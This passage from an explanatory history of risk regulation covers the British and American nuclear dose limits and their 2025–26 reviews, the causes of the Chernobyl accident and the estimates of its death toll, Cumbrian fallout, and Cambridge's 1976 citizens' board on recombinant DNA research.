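Two hypothetical plants show the effect. Plant A has 100 neighbours who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Plant B has 10,000 neighbours who each face a risk of 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths at each plant is therefore 0.01 a year. A new filter would halve the risk at either plant, preventing 0.005 deaths a year, or 0.2 over 40 years. At £2 million per death prevented, the filter's benefit is worth £400,000 (ignoring the discount economists apply to future benefits).

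| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each neighbour | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Deaths prevented in 40 years | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value at £2 million per death | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Disproportion factor | 10 | 1 |
| Most that the plant must spend | £4 million | £400,000 |

If the filter costs £1 million, Plant A must buy it and Plant B need not, although it would prevent the same number of deaths at both. The factor of 10 directs more money to Plant A's neighbours for reasons of fairness, because each of them bears 100 times the risk of someone living beside Plant B. But spending the money this way can save fewer lives. The filter at Plant A costs £5 million per death prevented, so the £1 million prevents 0.2 deaths. If the money could go to measures that cost £2 million per death prevented, it would prevent 0.5.

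### How one in a million became 0.02 millisieverts

Inspectors can measure or estimate a radiation dose, but they cannot measure a risk of one in a million. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear inspection from the HSE, has nine numerical targets based on the bands. Each has an upper level that a new plant should meet and a lower "objective", below which inspectors normally stop asking for improvements.

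Britain measures dose in sieverts. One sievert is 100 rem, and a millisievert (mSv) is 100 millirem. The ONR uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, however small it is. The model puts the risk of a fatal cancer at 5 percent per sievert. To find the dose that carries a yearly risk of one in a million, the ONR divides:

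0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv a year.

The ONR's objective for anyone outside a nuclear site is a dose of no more than 0.02 mSv a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. People in Cornwall, where the ground gives off more radon gas, receive 8.3 mSv. One transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the yearly objective. The average dose from the Three Mile Island accident was about half the objective.

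Fingleton, an economist whom the prime minister had asked to review nuclear regulation, used these comparisons in November 2025 to argue that the objective was far too strict. The comparison is strange, because the same model gives an average person receiving 2.7 mSv a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above the British limit for industrial risks. The legal dose limit for the public, 1 mSv a year, corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000.

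These figures weaken the claim that nobody could reasonably tolerate a larger dose, since people move to Cornwall and fly without asking about radiation. But like Häfele's comparison with natural radiation, they do not justify a company exposing its neighbours.

The history of the targets is a stronger argument for reviewing them. In 2006 the nuclear inspectorate lowered its dose objectives because companies had found ways to reduce average doses in the industry. Fingleton quotes the ONR's admission that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Lowering the objectives makes some sense under ALARP, since what one plant has achieved may be practicable at another. But lower doses are not evidence of how much risk is tolerable, and a company that voluntarily reduces doses further than required may make the rules stricter for everyone.

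The targets for workers also do not follow from the one-in-a-million figure. The objective for employees who work with radiation, 1 mSv a year, was set by judging where it was sensible to stop. By the ONR's calculation, that dose carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times higher than one in a million.

### The British review and its recommendations

Fingleton thought the legal principle of ALARP was sound but that both companies and regulators concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". Companies found it easier to add another safeguard than to argue with an inspector. They seldom compared costs and benefits numerically, although they had detailed estimates of the risks.

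Fingleton gave examples from the British assessment of Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors objected to how high the plant would lift its spent fuel, because Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor, had a limit of 30 centimetres. One alternative required a ramp 230 metres long. The ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The company also added fine filters to the ventilation, which reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit, a gain Fingleton calls negligible. If a million people each avoided that much radiation every year, the linear model would predict one fewer death in 200 years.

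Defenders of the ONR's objectives reply that the objectives only tell inspectors when to stop pressing for lower doses, and that companies are free to argue that a higher dose is as low as reasonably practicable. Fingleton answered that the ONR also describes the objectives as reflecting modern standards, so companies and inspectors treat them as requirements. His cases support this account of how companies and inspectors behave, but because he selected them, they cannot show how often excessive caution occurs or how much of Britain's high construction cost it explains.

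Three of the 2025 British review's 47 recommendations concern the limits on risk. Recommendation 6 is that the government, not the regulators, should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat any risk in the broadly acceptable band as already low enough, unless they have strong and compelling reasons not to. Recommendation 7 is that regulators should then revise their numerical targets to match, in line with international levels. Recommendation 8 is that the government should replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportionality. Officials and courts would consider the size and likelihood of the harm, the cost and difficulty of preventing it, and whether the safety measure might stop a desirable activity.

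The recommendations would change what the two hypothetical plants have to do. Suppose a simple repair at Plant B costs £50,000 and prevents £400,000 worth of harm. Current law requires the repair, even though the risk is already very low. Under recommendation 6, Plant B could normally skip it. At Plant A, recommendation 8 would remove the presumption that the company must spend more than the benefit is worth, so the company might no longer have to buy the £1 million filter.

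Fingleton argues that ministers should be involved because setting a limit means deciding how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. The government can consider the 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that a reactor the size of those at Hinkley Point C might save each year by replacing gas, but a regulator deciding about one filter cannot. However, the government also wants to build reactors, and the AEC's experience of promoting and regulating the same industry is a reason for caution. If ministers set a limit while trying to speed up construction, it may fail to convince the people living nearby even if it is reasonable.

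The case law on gross disproportion is confused. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about factory workers with damaged hearing, Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding. The law firm Burges Salmon considers recommendation 8 an attempt to put Lord Mance's view into effect.

### What the British government accepted

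The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but not all as proposed. In its response of 13 March, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it agreed that 0.02 mSv was overly conservative but kept the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and the HSE's framework of bands. Ministers promised that a panel of independent experts would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026, and expected regulators to publish new guidance in December.

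The UK government also declined to drop gross disproportion. It said it would define the term in law after a consultation to ensure that the change did not reduce protection for workers and the public. The test would still favour safety over cost, but the definition may specify by how much. The government also promised to let the ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth when it regulates, a power Fingleton had wanted for the whole system.

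The King announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May 2026. The government had not yet introduced it when barristers at 39 Essex Chambers published *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) on 28 July, so the paper describes what the bill might contain. The barristers warned that changing the test in the Health and Safety at Work Act could affect every hazardous industry, including those where nobody has complained about excessive caution. Ministers had hoped to finish defining gross disproportion by the end of 2026, but had given themselves until the end of 2027 for legislation in general. No change to the legal test seems to have taken effect by December 2026.

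### The American order of May 2025

In the United States, President Donald Trump pressed for looser limits. Executive Order 14300, which he signed on 23 May 2025, told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. The American Institute of Physics quotes the order as saying that the model and the rule "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". The NRC was to consider fixed limits instead, and operators would not have to reduce doses below them.

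In its proposed rule, published in July 2026, the NRC rejected the main scientific claim. It found no better model that scientists generally supported, and kept the linear one for setting limits. It acknowledged that a few extra deaths from low doses would be undetectable among the 20 percent of Americans who die of solid cancers anyway, but it found no evidence for a safe threshold high enough to be useful. One analysis it cited concluded that if a threshold existed, it would be no higher than 1 rem, while the legal limit for workers is 5 rem a year.

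The NRC proposed abolishing ALARA. Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", taking stricter protective measures as doses passed successive thresholds. The general dose limits would stay the same, but operators could apply for higher limits for members of the public in particular cases. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC also proposed higher limits for the radiation people receive from plants' routine discharges.

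The NRC argued that "reasonably" had lost its meaning in practice. Companies spent widely differing amounts to avoid a given dose, generally far more than the NRC's published value. In 2021 it had refused petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that the rule required only reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. It now said that this reading was still correct but that inspectors and companies had not followed it.

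The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) pointed to a contradiction. If every dose adds some risk, an operator who can avoid a dose cheaply should do so, yet the proposal would remove the general duty to try. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied to such criticism that the limits were not changing. "We're just removing the ambiguity," he told reporters (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026).

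Keeping the limits unchanged does not guarantee that doses will stay low. A worker who received the American limit of 5 rem in a year would face a 1 in 400 risk of a fatal cancer from that year's exposure, based on the British figure of 5 percent per sievert. Very few workers come near that limit, partly because of the duty to keep reducing doses. Pappas (2026) also warned in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. It is hard to predict how much doses would rise, because companies may keep their existing equipment and habits.

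The evidence of overspending supports a narrower remedy. An expert group convened by the American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear engineers and scientists, recommended applying ALARA as originally intended, by balancing costs and benefits. The society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* also quotes the group's warning that damage to the NRC's independence, real or perceived, would undermine its credibility. The NRC considered a clarification but concluded that it would not solve the problem permanently.

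The expected savings are modest. The NRC estimated them at about $9.5 million a year for industry and $1 million for regulators. Even if all the industry savings went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. Nieh did not expect major changes at existing plants and thought most of the benefit would go to companies designing new ones.

The public could comment until 31 August, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA. McDermott reported in July that the NRC expected to finish its rule within months, but the NRC had apparently not published a final version by early December 2026.

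### Which parts were calculated

Each of these limits combines measurements or estimates with decisions that no measurement could supply.

| Limit | Calculated or estimated | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Kalkar, 1978 | What experts know about possible accidents | How sure they must be, and that citizens bear the rest |
| American safety goals, 1986 | Existing death rates and the plant's own risk | 0.1 percent, the one-mile and ten-mile areas, and which harms count |
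| British bands, 1988 and 1992 | Death rates in dangerous jobs and on roads | Using those as the benchmark, and dividing by ten for the public |
| ALARP | Deaths prevented and cost | The factor for gross disproportion |
| 0.02 mSv a year | Cancer risk per sievert at high doses | One in a million, and assuming that the risk stays proportional at low doses |

The value of preventing a death belongs partly in each column. Economists calculate it from surveys, but someone has to decide to base it on people's willingness to pay and to double it for cancer deaths.

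Decisions about tolerable risk still rely heavily on calculation. Without it, nobody could tell whether a reactor came within a factor of ten of the American goals, or notice that the British objective for workers was 50 times looser than the one for neighbours. Calculation also shows what a choice costs, such as the £5 million per death at Plant A, a figure that anyone who calls the factor of 10 fair has to defend.

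In 2026 the British government and the NRC both faced pressure to change their limits. Both left the cancer estimates alone and proposed to change how cautious to be with them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American group that supports new reactors, made the same distinction, noting that dose limits rest on judgements about acceptable risk. A new study of low doses could show that such a judgement has unexpected consequences, but residents of Oxford or Harrisburg who receive the dose might still want a say in making it.

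## Chernobyl, 1986: how experts and publics read the accident

A limit on risk protects people only if the estimate that officials compare with it is roughly right. In February 1986 *Soviet Life*, a magazine the Soviet embassy in Washington published for American readers, ran *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat* (Rylskii, 1986), a cheerful article about the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the nearby town of Pripyat. Asked how safe such plants were, Ukraine's minister of power, Vitalii Skliarov, replied, "The odds of a meltdown are one in 10,000 years." The plant's chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, added that even if the incredible happened, automatic systems "would shut down the reactor in a matter of seconds". On 26 April one of the plant's four reactors exploded, and the emergency shutdown probably contributed to the explosion.

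Skliarov did not say whether his figure applied to each reactor or to the whole country. If it applied to each reactor, it matched the American design goal. The Soviet Union's 15 Chernobyl-type reactors had together run for little more than 100 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance that one of them would have melted down by then was about 1 percent.

Other Soviet officials had made similar claims to experts abroad. In 1983 the journal of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* by Semenov, a Soviet engineer who was the agency's head of nuclear energy and safety. He called a serious loss-of-coolant accident in these reactors "practically impossible" because the water ran through more than 1,000 separate circuits. A note described this as his personal view. His argument covered a single broken pipe, but not a power surge that could burst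 many pipes at once.

Some Soviet officials were privately less confident. Samoylov (1983), a KGB officer in Moscow, wrote in a May memorandum that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous in the country because it was practically impossible to add a protective shell around their reactors.

### From an electrical test to an explosion

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow the neutrons and ordinary water to carry away the heat. Slow neutrons keep the chain reaction going, and water absorbs some of them. When the water in an RBMK boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so the reaction could speed up. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where the voids are steam bubbles. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

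The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that the effect of losing water on reactivity depended on the state of the core. With fresh fuel, losing water reduced reactivity. With older fuel, losing all the water would have added four to five times the reactivity needed to make a reactor's power multiply within a fraction of a second. The design documents had said that losing water would reduce reactivity in both conditions.

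The accident happened during a test of a safety measure. If the plant lost its outside power, the diesel generators would take time to start, and engineers hoped the still-spinning turbine could power the cooling pumps until they did. Earlier attempts had failed, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016). Electrical specialists planned the new test and assumed it would not affect the reactor, so nobody closely examined the test's nuclear risks.

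On 25 April the operators began to reduce power, but the electricity grid controller asked them to wait. The reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours, with its emergency cooling system disconnected for the test. Late that evening the operators began reducing power again, aiming for at least 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of the maximum. Shortly after midnight, power fell to 30 megawatts.

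At such low power, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons. To compensate, the operators pulled most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, out of the core. They could raise the power to only 200 megawatts, but went ahead with the test. They had also switched on all eight main pumps, which filled the core with water very close to boiling. With few rods and little steam in the core, even a small increase in boiling could now have a large effect on the power.

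At 1:23 a.m. the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was powering slowed too. Less water flowed through the core, more of it turned to steam, and the reaction strengthened. Within a minute an operator pressed the emergency button to drive all the control rods back in.

The control rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and for the first few seconds they could strengthen the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, the graphite displaced this water. Since graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the bottom of the core grew stronger before the absorbing part arrived.

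Soviet experts calculated that power reached 100 times the normal maximum within four seconds. The fuel shattered and turned the surrounding water to steam. The space around the core could withstand two fuel channels bursting, but many more burst at once. The steam lifted a cover plate weighing at least 1,000 tonnes, which tore open the remaining channels. A second explosion threw pieces of the core out of the building, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped for about nine days.

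### How the official cause changed

The Soviet leadership knew within ten weeks of the accident that the reactor's design was partly to blame. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, told the Politburo that the reactor had "serious flaws" but that the staff's mistakes were the key cause.

In August, Soviet scientists presented their findings to more than 500 experts in Vienna. In *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues (1986) admitted that the void coefficient could be positive but blamed "a combination of several unlikely events". They did not mention that inserting the control rods could increase the power. According to Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, the delegation's leader, Valeri Legasov, said that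 the designer had left out the sequence of human actions behind the accident because it was so unlikely.

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then had one week to write its own account, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" and said that features of the reactor had made their effects worse. INSAG warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong, but found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for others.

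Western analysts soon had trouble reproducing the power surge on their computers. With the data from Vienna, the steam effect alone seemed too weak, so they suggested that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect in 1987. A Soviet commission later reported that engineers had discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer had informed other plants and promised to change the rods, but never did. Most people involved apparently thought that the conditions needed for the effect would not occur.

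In 1992 INSAG published a revised account, INSAG-7, which withdrew or weakened several charges against the operators.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so, and it probably did not affect the accident |
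| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They kept too few control rods in the core | True, but they did not know that this could make the reactor unstable |

The plant's design made the last violation easy to commit. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided stood 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power even across the core.

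INSAG now put more weight on the reactor's design and on poor "safety culture" (a term it had coined in 1986) among Soviet designers and regulators as well as operators. An accident at Leningrad in 1975 had pointed to weaknesses in the RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned its causes. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse had not been passed on before Three Mile Island.

In its new account, INSAG still considered it reprehensible that the operators had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for the accident, disputed parts of INSAG-7 too. In the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected its claim that the high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core. INSAG did not claim to know for certain what had started the surge.

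### A design that others would not have licensed

Nuclear organisations in the West said that such an accident could not happen in their reactors. The European Nuclear Society stated that the RBMK would not have been licensed elsewhere, because it was prone to power surges and lacked full containment. British engineers who studied the RBMK in the mid-1970s had already concluded that it would not meet British safety requirements.

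Chernobyl's reactor was also physically very different from a typical Western one. Boiling would have slowed the reaction in a typical Western reactor, and the containment at Three Mile Island had held. Someone living beside a pressurised water reactor in 1986 therefore had little reason to expect this particular accident there.

But Soviet and Western designs differed less than the reply suggested. The European Nuclear Society wrote that no other type of reactor combined graphite with water cooling, but the United States had one at Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for weapons and also supplied electricity. It too lacked a full containment building, though unlike at Chernobyl, boiling of the cooling water reduced its power. The government ran it without a civilian licence, shut it down in January 1987 and never restarted it. Canada's CANDU reactors have a positive void coefficient,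 meaning that boiling tends to increase their power, yet several countries have licensed them because they have containment and two fast, independent shutdown systems.

The reply also addressed the reactor but not the people who had vouched for it. Skliarov and Fomin had cited a very low probability of an accident and promised automatic protection. Experts in other countries gave the public similar assurances, and few listeners could tell which ones rested on good analysis. The physicist Robert Sachs, a strong supporter of nuclear power, told Time that people who knew Soviet safety policy had wondered how the country had avoided a big accident for so long. Most of the public heard of these doubts only after the explosion.

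Western spokesmen then repeated an account that proved incomplete. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they stressed the differences between Soviet and Western reactors but also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. If human error was the main cause, a better design was only a partial answer. Maize, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Time that such a series of mistakes was "not at all inconsistent" with what his group had seen at American plants.

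The Soviet government had also kept silent at first. Greenwald (1986) reported in *Deadly Meltdown* that the first warning abroad came from the Forsmark plant in Sweden, where technicians noticed unusual radiation readings on the morning of 28 April. One American news agency then reported 2,000 deaths, while the Soviet government reported two. More than a year later, Soviet citizens were still criticising their leaders for the concealment, according to the CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident*.

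Like Three Mile Island, Chernobyl was a signal event, but it also killed people. It was strong evidence against the Soviet risk estimate for the RBMK and much weaker evidence about the chance of a meltdown in Pennsylvania or Suffolk. Still, it gave people everywhere a reason to ask who had checked the safety assurances they received, and whether anyone could have published a different conclusion.

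### Thirty deaths, 4,000 or 60,000

Two people died at the plant within hours, and radiation killed another 28 within about three months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. INSAG-1 counted 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency crews. Doctors later confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 people.

The clearest effect on the wider public was thyroid cancer in people who were children at the time, many of whom had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine. The United Nations committee on radiation found more than 6,000 cases by 2005, 15 of them fatal. Tablets of ordinary iodine can protect the thyroid if children take them early enough. In Warsaw, hundreds of children queued for a dose three days after the accident, according to WTOP's *From the Archives* (2016).

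All larger estimates of the death toll are projections. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the accident. The Forum relied on calculations that the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues had published in 1996.

| Group | People | Average dose | Projected cancer deaths |
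|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency workers, 1986 and 1987 | 200,000 | 100 mSv | 2,200 |
| Evacuees | 135,000 | 10 mSv | 160 |
| Residents of the most contaminated areas | 270,000 | 50 mSv | 1,600 |
| Residents of other contaminated areas | 6.8 million | 7 mSv | 5,000 |

The first three groups account for the figure of 4,000. Members of the fourth received much smaller doses, but there were so many of them that including them raises the figure to about 9,000.

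Other researchers included the rest of Europe in their projections. In 2006 Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 deaths across the continent by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. That year two British scientists, Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, projected 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament. They multiplied a collective dose (the sum of everyone's individual doses) of 600,000 sieverts by an assumed risk of 5 to 10 percent per sievert.

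The Forum's table implies a risk of about 11 percent per sievert for the most exposed groups. Fairlie and Sumner therefore reached their higher total by counting many more people, not by assuming that radiation was more dangerous. Most of these additional people received a smaller dose than they would get from natural radiation in a year.

Whether those people belong in the total depends on whether the linear no-threshold model is right. Šimić, Mikuličić and Vuković argue in *Risk from Nuclear Power Utilization after Fukushima Accident* that the model inflates the toll, because researchers can measure harm only at doses above 100 or 200 mSv. A threshold that high would also exclude most of the 4,000. They also claim that small doses may be beneficial, citing low cancer rates among residents of Taiwanese flats built with radioactive steel. That comparison did not properly allow for how young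 the residents were, and later studies found more leukaemia among them than expected.

The NRC's 2026 review found no good evidence for a threshold that high. But it concluded that harm at low doses is undetectable, so no one can confirm the larger projections either. The UN committee declined to project deaths at low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable.

In 2006 Greenpeace published a much higher estimate of about 200,000 extra deaths from all causes in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine between 1990 and 2004. The estimate came from comparing death rates in more and less contaminated regions. This is weaker evidence than the dose calculations, because poverty, alcohol and failing hospitals also raised death rates after the Soviet Union collapsed, and did so more in some regions than in others.

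A minister who wants to know how many deaths doctors have linked to the accident can reasonably use a figure below 100. A minister choosing between reactors and coal needs a projection, and should apply the same assumptions to small doses of coal smoke. The choice of figure can also affect the people concerned. Šimić and colleagues attribute an estimated 1,250 suicides and thousands of abortions after the accident to fear of radiation. These figures are also uncertain, but the Forum likewise considered damage to mental health the accident's largest public health problem.

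### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In early May 1986 heavy rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the cloud posed no risk to health in Britain. On 20 June the government nevertheless banned the sale and slaughter of sheep from parts of Cumbria, because radioactivity in some lambs exceeded the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Officials expected to lift the ban after three weeks.

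The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the affected farmers and began publishing his findings in 1989. The scientists advising the government had expected the caesium to bind to the soil, so that the grass would soon be clean and the lambs would excrete the caesium they had already eaten. Caesium does bind to clay soils, which scientists had studied most, but in the acid, peaty soil of the fells it stayed available to plants, and sheep kept eating it. In July 1986 the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions in Cumbria and north Wales ended only in 2012.

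The scientists also gave advice that ignored how hill farms worked. They suggested keeping sheep in the cleaner valley fields for longer, but farmers needed that grass to make winter feed. Some officials suggested straw as feed, which farmers knew the sheep would not eat. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it reduced the sheep's uptake of caesium. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in pens, so the results would mean little. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reasons.

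Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials insisted that its chemical fingerprint matched Chernobyl's. Later measurements indicated that only about half of it came from Chernobyl, and the rest from weapons tests and Sellafield, including the fire. Farmers wondered why nobody had published thorough measurements of the fells before 1986.

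Wynne found that farmers could have accepted uncertainty from scientists, since they dealt with uncertain weather and prices every year. They lost trust because officials had sounded certain, then changed their forecast without clearly explaining the error. Some farmers also depended on Sellafield for jobs, or had relatives there, and kept their doubts to themselves, which an opinion poll might have recorded as acceptance.

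Wynne's interviews show how trust broke down in one farming community, but not how common the reaction was elsewhere. The farmers understood grazing, but it took soil scientists to explain why the caesium remained. The health risk was small. Eating a kilogram of lamb contaminated to the legal limit would give a dose of about 0.015 mSv, roughly a fifth of the dose from a transatlantic flight. The farmers lost money and control over their work for years because of a risk that fell mainly on other people.

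### Beck and the limits of insurance

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had almost finished *Risk Society* when the reactor exploded, and he added a preface about it. He argued that industrial countries had learned to manage ordinary accidents by calculating their frequency, insuring against them and compensating the victims. In his view, nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards could not be managed this way, because their effects could cross borders and reach people not yet born, and victims often could not prove who had harmed them. The Cumbrian farmers, more than 2,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, seemed to fit this description.

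Beck later tested claims that a technology was safe by asking whether private insurers would cover it. Engineers called reactors safe, but insurers would not cover the full cost of a catastrophe, and governments capped what operators had to pay. Beck took the insurers' refusal as a judgment on reactor safety by a profession with money at stake.

But insurers may also refuse because a single accident could cost more than they can pay. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is only $1 million a year, but an insurer would need access to $100 billion in case the accident happened next week. It might decline even if everyone agreed on the probability. Insurers do cover some risks that are very hard to estimate, such as terrorist attacks, if they can limit their losses or share them with a government.

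Beck was right that a cap on liability leaves victims or taxpayers with part of the risk. But "incalculable" is too strong for the harm from Chernobyl. The projections from Cardis to Fairlie and Sumner differ by a large factor, yet they rule out both a negligible toll and tens of millions of deaths. A country choosing its power stations also needs to compare reactors with coal, which it cannot do if it treats the risk from reactors as incalculable. Häfele started from a similar doubt about experience and calculation in 1973 and still favoured building reactors.

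### Different national decisions

Italians voted on nuclear power in November 1987, eighteen months after the accident. They decided whether to repeal three measures: the government's power to choose sites against the wishes of local councils, subsidies for towns that hosted plants, and a law that let the national electricity company take part in reactor projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 percent of valid votes on each question favoured repeal. Closing the country's plants was not on the ballot, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, stopped construction and closed the last operating plants by 1990.

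In France, the Ministry of Agriculture announced on 6 May 1986 that the country's distance from Chernobyl had completely spared it from fallout. Measurements soon showed otherwise, and citizens who distrusted the official figures founded their own radiation laboratory, CRIIRAD. France still continued its reactor programme, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose from about 65 percent in 1985 to about 75 percent in 1990.

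Sweden received much more fallout than France. Time reported that Sweden's prime minister, Ingvar Carlsson, complained bitterly of radioactive iodine and caesium "over our fields, forests, marshes and lakes". Swedes had voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power eventually. After Chernobyl the government planned to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped those dates in 1991, when reactors were still producing about half of the country's electricity. Britain approved Sizewell B in March 1987, less than a year after the accident.

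The amount of fallout does not explain these differences. Italy got less than 5 percent of its electricity from reactors, so it could give them up far more easily than France, which had little coal or gas of its own and had already built most of its nuclear plants. By the early 1990s Italy was importing more than a tenth of its electricity, much of it from France. The contrast fits Fischhoff and colleagues' argument that people decide whether to accept a risk by comparing it with the alternatives. French voters also had no referendum, and the largest parties supported the nuclear programme. France's decision to continue is therefore weak evidence that French people considered the risk acceptable.

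## Communities asked to consent, from 1976

A referendum or a parliament decides for a whole country, but the people who live beside a laboratory or a waste store bear most of the risk. Since the 1970s, some governments and companies have asked these people for their consent. Residents have bargained over who inspects the site, who can stop the work, and what the community gets in return, but rarely over the estimated probability of an accident.

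### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard University planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms and usually put them into bacteria. The bacteria were mostly strains of *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain might infect people or spread resistance to antibiotics, and nobody knew how likely this was. On 23 June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, published guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, where fans keep the air pressure low so that air leaks in rather than out.

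The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its first public hearing on the same day. At a second hearing on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month pause in P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up a review board.

The Cambridge city manager, James Sullivan, chose local residents for the board, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The letter establishing the board (City of Cambridge, 1976) explains that he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute had begun among scientists, few of whom were undecided. The board could hire consultants and ask for the universities' laboratory plans, but the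 council kept the final decision.

The members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and another 25 hours of deliberation. In December they agreed unanimously that research up to P3 could go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

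P3 experiments had to use bacteria so weak that no more than about one cell in 100 million should preserve the new genes outside the laboratory. Each university had to train its workers in safety and try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in the workers' intestines. The National Library of Medicine notes that the universities' safety committees had to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists. The committees also needed a community member with no ties to the university.

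The council rejected a complete ban and adopted these rules unanimously on 7 February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had proposed the ban, voted for the rules but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The council also created a permanent five-member committee to oversee the research. Committee members toured Harvard's new $600,000 laboratory in October 1978 (Chira, 1978, *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*). When companies wanted to manufacture products with the technique, the council recalled the review board to study that too (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

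The board accepted the NIH's containment levels and its risk estimate of one in 100 million instead of producing its own estimate, and added protections for technicians and neighbours. People on both sides respected the result. The Harvard Crimson quoted praise from the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it.

Cambridge was an easier case than a nuclear site. The council could tighten its rules or stop the experiments at any time, and within a few years the NIH relaxed its own guidelines because no harm had appeared. The universities were also among the city's largest employers.

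### Yucca Mountain

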